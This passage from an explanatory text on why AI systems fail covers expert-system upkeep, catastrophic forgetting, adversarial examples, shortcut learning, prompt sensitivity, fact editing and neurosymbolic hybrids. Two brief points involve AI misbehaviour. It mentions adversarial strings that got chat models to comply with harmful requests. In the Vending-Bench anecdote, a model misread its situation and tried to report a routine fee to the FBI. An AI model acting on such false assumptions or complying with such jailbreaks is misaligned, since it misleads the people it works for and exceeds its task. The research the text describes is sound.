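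### Keeping thousands of rules up to date

A diagnosis of measles for a car is obviously wrong, but the errors caused by out-of-date rules are harder to notice. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from tens of thousands of possible parts when ordering a computer, and some orders combined parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones. XCON, which John McDermott developed at Carnegie Mellon University under the name R1, used rules to correct each order and work out where the parts should go. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

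XCON could fail on each new product because it had no rules for the new parts until somebody wrote them. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and later grew to 2,500, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*. It eventually reached 6,200. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is roughly ten to twelve changed rules every working day.

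Changing one rule can also affect others. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of three rules, "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", which may be far apart in a large collection. Someone who edits the first may not realise that D depends on it. Most of the DEC engineers who took over XCON had never worked on AI and didn't know the system's programming language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

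AT&T tried to make maintenance easier with PROSE, a similar program for telephone equipment. One of its rules limited the number of circuit packs of one type in a seven-slot shelf to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. PROSE checked its product knowledge for contradictions, much as a compiler checks a program. Its language had no "not" and no true "or", which kept the checking fast, as Levesque and Brachman's work on simple languages would suggest. Wright and colleagues found that the checking greatly helped with maintenance. But a consistency check can't detect an outdated rule, and some AT&T products changed almost as fast as DEC's.

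### Cyc's missing common sense

Writing the rules was also slow. Experts often couldn't put into words the knowledge behind their judgements, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and programmers had to translate what they did say into formal rules. Common sense is even harder to collect because people rarely state it. Lenat (1995) lists facts his team entered in Cyc by hand, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

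Cyc was meant to fix brittleness by supplying this background to any program that needed it. By 1995, after eleven years and about a hundred person-years of work, the team had entered roughly a million statements. The total eventually reached about 30 million, after an estimated 2,000 person-years of work and at an estimated cost of $200 million. That is only about $7 a statement, but nobody knew how many statements would be enough. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually learn by reading on its own, but after forty years it still could not.

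Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other because a company chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But the company selling Cyc still had to interview experts and enter new knowledge for each customer. There is no public evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary expert systems, although Cyc was not entered in the public tests that might have provided some.

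### The frame problem

Even a complete description of a room goes out of date when something moves. The frame problem, which came up in the example of John's breakfast, is that classical logic needs a separate statement for everything an action leaves unchanged. If a household robot's program has 100 facts about the home and 50 possible actions, it could need nearly 100 × 50 = 5,000 such statements, for example that carrying a tray from the living room to the kitchen doesn't change the color of the walls.

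A planning program from 1971 called STRIPS used a convention instead. Each action lists the facts it adds and deletes, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same:

```
carry tray to kitchen
   delete:  in(tray, living_room)
   add:     in(tray, kitchen)
```

If a tray with a cup on it is moved from the living room to the kitchen, a symbolic program that updates only the tray's location will still record the cup as being in the living room. The mistake is discovered only when the robot goes to fetch the cup. A programmer can add a rule that objects on a tray move with it, then an exception for a cup that falls off. Reiter published a compact logical solution to the frame problem in 1991, but it still requires someone to list everything that could change each fact.

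### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network can learn from new examples without new rules, but this may destroy what it learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that included a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums that included a 2. After one pass through the new sums, it made serious errors on the old ones. At first, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

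This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights. Consider a unit that multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. Both weights are 0.5:

| | Inputs | Target | Output before new training | Output after new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old example | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New example | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training on the new example lowers the first weight to 0 but doesn't change the second, because its input is 0. The answer to the old example is now wrong, although weights of 0 and 1 would have given the right answer to both. Alternating between the two examples during training would have produced those weights.

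The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones during training, but developers then have to keep the old data and use computing time to retrain on it. They also have to test the old abilities, because a network can do well on the new task even after losing them. Transformers can forget in the same way when developers train them further on a narrow subject.

### Adversarial examples

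Networks can also fail on inputs that look familiar to people. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs can fail in this way.

Suppose a unit decides whether a picture shows a cat. The picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01:

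```
original picture     total  4              probability of "cat"  98%
effect of attack     10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10
altered picture      total  4 − 10 = −6    probability of "cat"  0.2%
```

Each change is tiny, but all 10,000 push the total in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the unit still recognises the cat. Real networks aren't linear, but they often respond to small changes as if they were.

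Developers can make a network harder to fool by training it on attacked pictures, but this reduces its accuracy on normal ones. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this with a network that classified small photographs. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, while its accuracy on normal pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues attacked language models too, finding strings of odd-looking text that made chat models comply with harmful requests.

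### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A system can fail without an attacker if its training data contain a misleading clue. In shortcut learning, the system relies on a feature that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The CoinRun agent did this when it ran to the right instead of looking for the coin.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At one, 34.2 per cent of the images showed pneumonia, and at the other only 1.2 per cent. The networks could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5:

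| | Score |
|---|---|
| Network, on new images from the two training hospitals | 0.931 |
| Going only by which hospital the image came from | 0.861 |
| Network, on images from a third hospital system | 0.815 |

The researchers noticed the problem because they had images from elsewhere. The network would have looked excellent if they had tested it only on images from the original hospitals. Adding data doesn't necessarily help. The shortcut was so useful because the data combined two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

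### Noise and damage

Networks tolerate some kinds of damage much better than rule-based programs do. In the family program, deleting mother(anna, ben) removes the answer about Carla's grandmother completely. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg damaged NETtalk, a network that converted English spelling into speech sounds, by adding a random amount to every weight. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction made little difference, and larger ones reduced accuracy gradually. When retrained, the damaged network learned faster than it had the first time.

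The robustness of neural networks has limits. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks trained on one kind of visual noise could beat people on that kind, but did poorly on another kind that looked much the same to people. Transformers also don't always degrade gradually when damaged. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight, out of billions, could make some language models unable to produce sensible text.

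### Irrelevant words and uneven abilities

Language models take instructions as ordinary text, so any word in a prompt can affect the answer. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to mathematics problems more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would get the answer wrong. A reader who saw only the final answer would have no reason to suspect that the added sentence had caused the error.

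Some reports of this sensitivity are exaggerated. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changes, such as spacing or capitalization, could shift one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Andong Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the variation comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the answers, the differences between prompts were much smaller. But formatting can't explain why models in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study changed their answers when a puzzle's rules were replaced with logically equivalent ones.

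Models may also do well on one task and badly on another that seems nearly identical. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The method is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A year later the reasoning model o1 scored 92 and 47 per cent. This suggests that reasoning helps a great deal but does not remove the bias towards familiar text.

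How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to where such gaps will be. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, got 13 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for people. Models have since improved at reading clocks, but a general gain in ability doesn't make a model equally dependable on every task. In February 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues compared 14 models working as agents and found that their reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in capability.

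### A hundred steps in a row

Small errors add up on long tasks, as they may have done in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the result, it will complete 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Error correction can change this dramatically:

| Method | Uncorrected errors per step | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
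| No correction | 1% | 37% |
| A checker finds and fixes nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority vote of three, with independent errors | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority vote of three, with half the errors shared | 0.51% | 60% |

Voting helps much less in the last row because all three answers contain the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues relied on voting to solve their 20-disk tower.

Errors may also make later errors more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple additions, along with everything they needed to do them. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, and models did worse when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes affected larger models too, but the effect largely disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps this way.

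In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, language models had to run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to restock the machine and eventually tried to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Yet on average the same model finished with more money than the one person who tried the task.

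In January 2026 Alexander Hägele and colleagues reported that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more their failures varied between attempts. Voting across attempts may help, since varied mistakes are easier to outvote, but varied failures are also harder to reproduce and repair. The 37 per cent figure can be too pessimistic for tasks such as programming, where the model can often learn from a failed test what to fix.

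### Editing a rule, a network or a fact

Suppose someone has wrongly recorded Dora as Ben's mother. In the logic program, replacing one line corrects the mistake and changes the answer about Carla's grandmother. Any side effects come from other rules that use the fact. They may be hard to foresee in a program as large as XCON, but someone can trace them and undo the edit.

Developers would have to train a network like Hinton's on the correction together with the old facts. Training it on the correction alone could change its answers about other relatives, because it uses some of the same weights for them as for Ben. The X-ray network needs more than one correction, because no single weight contains its shortcut. Its developers would have to collect better-balanced images, retrain it and test it again at other hospitals.

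Retraining a large language model for one fact is expensive and has side effects. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it made it more likely to hallucinate. Researchers have therefore tried to edit facts directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in one layer of a transformer so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded.

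In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to update related facts. If a model is edited to say that the mother of Carla's father, Ben, is Anna rather than Dora, it might still name Dora as Carla's grandmother. Earlier tests also overstated how often the edits themselves worked. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that edits worked in 38.5 per cent of realistic question-answering tests, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had supplied the correct preceding words while the model produced its answer, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another. The editing methods failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

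Putting the correct fact in the prompt avoids changing any weights, but it works only while the fact is there and the model uses it.

| | Symbolic system | Earlier connectionist system | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical trigger** | A case or product that the rules don't cover | Data unlike the training examples, or training on a new task | Irrelevant text, an unusual version of a familiar task, or a long series of steps |
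| **How the failure looks** | No answer, or a wrong one reached by valid steps | A normal-looking output, often with high confidence | Fluent text or a plausible action with a mistake in it |
| **Who is likely to notice** | A user when the answer is missing or absurd; an expert when a rule is out of date | Someone who tests old tasks or data from elsewhere | Someone who checks the answer, or a program that tests the result |
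| **Usual repair** | Edit or add a rule | Retrain with old and new examples | Change the prompt, train further or edit a fact |
| **Main side effect** | Other conclusions may change | Earlier abilities may get worse | Related facts may stay wrong, and other abilities may suffer |

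## Does combining the systems remove their failures?

The usual repairs treat each kind of system separately. A neurosymbolic system instead joins a neural network to an explicit symbolic component, so that each part can make up for the other's weaknesses. Three designs are common:

| Design | What the network does | What the symbolic component does |
|---|---|---|
| Translate and solve | Turns a question into formulas | Derives the answer from the formulas |
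| Propose and check | Writes a complete answer, such as a proof or a program | Accepts or rejects the answer |
| Guided search | Suggests which step to try next | Applies the step, rules out illegal ones and keeps track of the search |

The effect of a mistake by the network depends on the design. In a guided search, a poor suggestion only wastes time. A checker rejects a wrong answer if it tests everything that matters, but a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. A mistake in translation is more serious because the solver then correctly answers the wrong question.

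### Translating a syllogism

Suppose a hospital's software has to check this argument: all opioids need a second signature, some drugs on the trolley are opioids, so some drugs on the trolley need a second signature. A language model translates it into formulas, in which ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x", → means "if ... then" and ∧ means "and":

```
premise 1      ∀x (opioid(x) → signature(x))
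premise 2      ∃x (trolley(x) ∧ opioid(x))
conclusion     ∃x (trolley(x) ∧ signature(x))
```

A theorem prover assumes that the conclusion is false, so that nothing on the trolley needs a second signature, and looks for a contradiction:

1. By premise 2, there is at least one opioid on the trolley. Call it d.
2. By premise 1, d needs a second signature.
3. By the assumption, d doesn't need one, because it is on the trolley. This contradicts step 2, so the conclusion follows.

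Suppose the model misreads "some" in premise 2 as "all" and writes ∀x (trolley(x) → opioid(x)). If a nurse asks whether everything on the trolley needs a second signature, the prover finds a proof that it does, using the premises that everything on the trolley is an opioid and that every opioid needs a second signature. Each step is valid, but the original premises allow for a packet of paracetamol on the trolley. The prover can't detect the mistake because it receives only the formulas.

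### Syllogisms with and without a prover

SemEval used syllogisms for its 2026 competition on content effects, Task 11. Systems had to judge whether each argument was valid, however believable it was. The content effect, CE, averages the differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. The final score was

```
score  =  accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))
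```

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without a symbolic component. In their hybrid, the model rewrote each argument in a standard form, with sentences like "All B are A", and an ordinary program looked the form up in a list. They didn't need a prover, because a syllogism can take only 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used such a list, and both teams report perfect scores. Gemini alone got about 98 per cent right, with a content effect of 2.13:

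```
hybrid          100 / (1 + ln 1)      =  100
Gemini alone     98 / (1 + ln 3.13)   =   46
```

The difference of 54 points comes from four wrong answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula exaggerates such small differences. A single wrong answer lowers a perfect score to about 58. Even an unbiased model that is right 98 per cent of the time will typically show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, because each of the four groups has only about 48 arguments.

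Accuracy and content effect are therefore more informative than the score. Kartáč and colleagues combined a small language model, Qwen3 4B, with a prover. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five language-model classifiers with the solver Z3. Each team used different models, and only the results for Gemini come from the official test set, so the useful comparisons are within each team:

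| Team | Who or what decides | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Language model | 98 | 2.1 |
| | List of valid forms | 100 | 0 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Language model, from the English | 84 | 14.7 |
| | Language model, from its own formulas | 79 | 20.2 |
| | Prover, from the model's formulas | 96 | 2.3 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote of five classifiers | 93.4 | 3.4 |
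| | Solver | 74.7 | 26.3 |
| | Vote, with the solver deciding 3–2 splits | 94.3 | 2.9 |

The prover helped the small model, Qwen, a lot, while Gemini had much less room to improve. Qwen could translate the arguments into formulas but was bad at judging them, and it did even worse when working from its own formulas than from the English.

In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, the solver alone did far worse than the vote. It judged nearly 98 per cent of the invalid arguments correctly but only 52 per cent of the valid ones. Translation errors usually break a link that a proof needs and seldom create a new one, so the solver misses proofs more often than it produces false ones like the one about the trolley. For example, the model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as if it meant that no humans are made of glass. When the solver decided only the close votes, it overturned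 the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. The gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between test runs.

The correct translation isn't always clear. Kartáč and colleagues took "It is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean that some flowers aren't plants, but the competition took it to mean that no flowers are. People also make mistakes when translating. The worked example in Muhamad and colleagues' paper starts with a premise about "some housecats", but all three sentences of its translation begin with "All". Syllogisms are also an easy case for translation, since they all fit one of 256 known forms and few arguments in a contract or a medical file do.

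### A robot with a planner

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. They compared a hybrid with π0, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received a correct plan, one step at a time. The hybrid used a symbolic planner to choose the moves, and small networks to locate the blocks and move the arm. The results are success rates in per cent:

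| Task | Hybrid | π0, end to end | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99 | 87 | 60 |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrids, treats these results as support for Apple's study of the same puzzle (Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*). But with three blocks, π0 failed mostly because of its movements, such as repeatedly missing a block it was trying to grasp, and a correct plan didn't help when the robot couldn't carry it out. If each move succeeds 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven will succeed about 38 per cent of the time, close to the actual 34. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93 per cent, close to the actual 95. Steadier movement could therefore explain nearly the whole gap with three blocks.

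The four-block result is better evidence that π0 failed to generalise. Both versions seemed to repeat the three-block routine, even the one given the right instructions.

The hybrid learned from less data than π0 but had more help. It trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a solved puzzle, while π0 trained on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle itself. Nobody wrote the puzzle's rules for the hybrid, but people labelled the steps in its demonstrations, its data showed which stacking steps were possible, and a user specified the start and the goal for the planner. Training it took 34 minutes and about an eightieth of the energy that Duggan and colleagues needed to fine-tune π0.

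Marcus acknowledges that this hybrid is purpose-built. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system for a wider range of simulated household tasks, in which a model that can interpret images writes a formal description of the problem and a symbolic search solves it. The system completed 90.3 to 99.5 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the simulator. But it also needs an explicit account of what each action changes, which is hard to provide for a real home.

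### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics suits hybrids unusually well, because a program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a checker that verifies every step. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Lean in a guided search:

1. It starts with a statement in Lean that needs a proof.
2. A neural network suggests possible next steps and estimates how promising each position is.
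3. Lean applies each step, rejects it if it is invalid, and otherwise returns what remains to be proved.
4. The search continues from the most promising positions until nothing remains to be proved.
5. During training, the network learns from the proofs it has found.

In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total score to silver-medal standard. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistake in those translations could have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For training, a language model had translated a very large number of problems automatically, and mistakes mattered less because a mistranslated problem can still be used for practice.

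Such a mistake is easy to make in Lean. No number x makes 1/x equal to 0, but Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience. A careless translation of "some number x makes 1/x equal to 0" therefore has a one-line proof.

After a proof passes Lean's check, mathematicians therefore still have to confirm that the Lean statement, and every definition it relies on, matches the theorem they had in mind. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important.

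### When the two parts mean different things

A mathematician can read a Lean statement, but a mismatch is harder to find when a network learns for itself what a symbol stands for. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If training rewards only correct stopping, the network might activate "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears, and the car would still stop every time. If developers then reused that network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on.

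The network in this example has satisfied the rule without learning what the words mean. In another of their examples, a network has to label three pictures of digits so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by calling every picture 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Developers can prevent such shortcuts by labelling the individual lights, pedestrians or digits, but these hybrids were attractive partly because they could learn from final answers without those labels.

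The other drawback that Marra and colleagues emphasise is the amount of computation required. Suppose the training data give only the sum of the digits in two pictures, say 3. To adjust the network, the system has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that give that sum: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. Two pictures allow 100 combinations of digits, but twenty allow 10²⁰. For addition, a program can avoid listing them all by keeping a running total. Many rules allow no such shortcut, and the general problem is at least as hard as the one SAT solvers face.

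Marra and colleagues object to the blanket claim that symbolic methods can't scale, and they describe several approximations. Some give upper and lower bounds on a probability, and the gap between them narrows the longer the program runs. This may be enough for training, but a vehicle has to act before the gap becomes very narrow, so its guarantee is weaker.

### Can a general model manage without a partner?

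In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed joining language models to Cyc. Cyc would reject a model's false statements, supply true ones for its training, and show the reasoning behind conclusions. The model would suggest new facts and rules for Cyc, whose existing ones people had spent decades entering by hand. This would address weaknesses in both systems, but Cyc could reject only statements that its own knowledge ruled out. For instance, it probably wouldn't have caught the false statement that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July.

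d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, wants a closer combination, with the recipe "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". A program extracts rules from a partly trained network, reasons with them and puts the results back into the network. For example, a network might learn from pictures of towers that "taller than" is transitive, and the same rule could then help it compare numbers. He argues that explicit rules also stop errors from accumulating, because a chain like "if A then B, if B then C" works the same way at any length.

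That is true only if the rules are exact. If they have exceptions, a chain of rules becomes less reliable as it gets longer, just as a task does when it has more steps. D'Avila Garcez accepts that extracted rules only approximate the network, and that extracting them from a large language model may be impossible.

The opposing view is that general models will learn to do these tasks themselves. Gemini's 98 per cent on syllogisms supports this. So does one of Duggan and colleagues' own tests, in which GPT-5 was given the rules of the Tower of Hanoi and pictures of the start and goal, and wrote an optimal plan in 84 per cent of 50 trials. OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. With a general model, developers also don't have to build a new symbolic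 component for each kind of task.

But GPT-5's other plans were all invalid. A general model can be more reliable if it calls a solver or writes a program, as models did in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. This seems more promising than training a model to do everything itself or building a separate hybrid for every task. However, it doesn't remove the translation problem, and it adds the problem of choosing a tool. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes both the choice of tools and the use of their results as often brittle, and warns that an early mistake can spread through a long series of steps.

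### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Whether a language model with tools is a success for the hybrid approach depends on how that approach is defined. Chiatti and colleagues write that the symbolic component can be "any computer program". Their examples include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, networks that respect the laws of physics, and commercial products in which ordinary code surrounds a neural network. In his own article, co-author d'Avila Garcez uses a narrower definition. He argues that a language model isn't neurosymbolic just because its input and output are symbols, or because its developers wrote it in a programming language. He does, however, count the combination of a model that writes code and the system that runs it.

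The broad definition of a hybrid is too loose for judging which approach works best. Nearly every AI product contains some ordinary code, so almost any successful product would count as evidence for hybrids. AlphaProof's results support joining a network to a proof checker, but they are hardly evidence for Lenat and Marcus's plan for Cyc or for extracting rules from networks.

Chiatti and colleagues instead use the broad definition to compare designs. They place each system on four scales: how explicit its reasoning is, what assurances it gives, how it exchanges knowledge with people, and how far knowledge guides its learning. They concede that their treatment is qualitative and that engineers would need measurements. Systems that count as neurosymbolic can differ greatly in the assurances they give. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, whereas a Python interpreter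 just runs the program the language model wrote, even if it is the wrong one.

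## Is the history of AI progress or a series of trade-offs?

Hybrids such as AlphaProof use a symbolic proof checker to guarantee that proofs are correct, which neural networks alone cannot do. The need for the checker shows that neural networks have not improved on symbolic systems in every respect, but it doesn't show that every advance in AI requires a trade-off.

Two views of AI's history are precise enough to test. On the progress view, a later system does at least as well as an earlier one on every measure when both do the same task, so a single clear loss would refute it. On the trade-off view, a gain on one measure requires a loss on another. A gain without a loss on any other measure would refute this view, but a list of losses doesn't establish it, because a loss can occur without being necessary.

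### Losing answers

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described science as long periods of work within a paradigm, a shared set of model solutions, problems and standards, until a revolution replaces it. He pointed out that a new paradigm can fail to explain things the old one explained. Some eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. They explained why metals are so alike by saying that all metals contain phlogiston and their ores do not. Lavoisier's chemistry explained burning much better but could not explain the likeness between metals, and chemists found a new explanation for it only much later.

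Something similar happened in AI. A logic program can show the derivation that produced its answer, while a language model can at best write an explanation, which may not match how it reached the answer.

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) allows for progress despite such losses. He proposed counting the problems a line of research has solved, weighting them by importance and subtracting the difficulties it has created. Suppose a new kind of system solves nine problems that the old one couldn't, but fails on two that the old one could solve. If every problem has a weight of one, the total rises by seven. If an engineer who verifies aircraft software gives each of the two lost problems a weight of five instead, the total falls by one. Laudan's measure can't be used to judge whether the change is progress until somebody chooses the weights, and people with different jobs will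 choose differently.

### Must a gain cost something?

Some trade-offs can be proved mathematically, as David Wolpert showed for learning in 1996. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of four cases, and a learner has seen the answers to three. If every possible rule is equally likely, the fourth answer is as likely to be "yes" as "no", so any learner will predict it correctly half the time on average. A learner that does better than this on some rules must do worse on others.

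However, the rules people care about are not equally likely. A language model can trade worse predictions of random strings, which nobody needs, for good predictions of English. Wolpert's result allows one learner to be better than others at everything people want, even though no learner can be best at everything. Minsky made the related point that even networks that designers try to keep neutral contain an assumption about which things are similar.

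Other proofs also depend on conditions, so each limits a particular kind of system more than the whole field. Levesque and Brachman's result, that a more expressive language can make reasoning much harder, applies to methods that must always give a complete and correct answer. The proof that language models invent rare facts applies to calibrated models, and a model can avoid some of those errors by abstaining or looking things up.

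Many losses have not been proven unavoidable. Lake and Baroni's transformer failed on new "jump" commands until they changed its training, so that failure was an engineering problem. A method can also fall behind because funders and researchers lose interest in it.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for progress is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019 by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He thinks AI researchers have repeatedly made the same mistake:

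1. They build their own understanding of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. The gains level off, partly because the added knowledge makes the program complicated.
4. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can make use of more computing, through search or learning, overtakes the program.

If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much computing after twenty years. A team that writes rules by hand can't speed up like that. The maintenance of XCON and the decades of work on Cyc both fit Sutton's account.

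Sutton's essay argues against relying on knowledge that people put in by hand, but it is often read as a case against symbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises it as saying that systems with large amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly outdone symbolic methods. Yet one of Sutton's main examples is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, which was a symbolic program that relied on search. Networks can also contain knowledge put in by hand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton in 2019 that the successful image networks had plenty of it. People had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and had labelled the training images.

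Sutton later turned his argument against language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people write, have no real goal and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. But he also told *Nature* that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake".

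Sutton's criticism applies less to reasoning models, because they learn from their own attempts at problems. But this learning usually stops when developers release the model, whereas he wants a system that keeps learning as it acts.

### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess allows a fairly clean comparison, because the task has hardly changed and games have clear results:

| Program | How it judged a position | How it looked ahead | Result |
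|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | A formula with about 8,000 features, largely the work of people | Search of over 100 million positions a second | Beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaZero (2018 match results) | A network that learned by playing against itself | Search of about 60,000 positions a second | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | A small network, with an older hand-written formula for some positions | Very fast search | Won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11 |

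Google DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games or advice. It searched far fewer positions than Stockfish because its network was better at selecting which ones to examine. Stockfish's developers then added a network small enough to run inside their fast search, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written formula for evaluating positions altogether.

This supports Sutton on one point, since learned judgement replaced judgement written by people. But search and explicitly stated rules remained. Rothschild cites AlphaZero's classical search as possible evidence that symbolic processing still matters in AI. The three programs also became stronger without losing the guarantee that every move is legal, which is a problem for the trade-off view. But they lost some transparency. Deep Blue's programmers could look up how many points a feature contributed, while nobody can read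 AlphaZero's judgement from its weights in that way.

Researchers have also tried to build chess programs that play without search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games. Without looking ahead, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. But it was trained on positions that the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated by searching, and it remained weaker than Stockfish.

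General language models did much worse. In August 2025 eight of them played in a chess tournament on Kaggle, a site for AI competitions. Kimi K2 lost its match to o3 because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move, even when allowed several attempts. Legal moves are among the first things a programmer puts into a chess program. This counts against the progress view, because a later and far more general system did worse at the same task. However, a language model can avoid this weakness by calling a chess program.

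### Translation from rules to networks

Machine translation began with rules. In 1954 researchers from IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Work on rule-based translation continued on a smaller scale after the ALPAC report. From 1977 a Canadian program called METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts suited the program because they use few words and repeat the same kinds of sentence.

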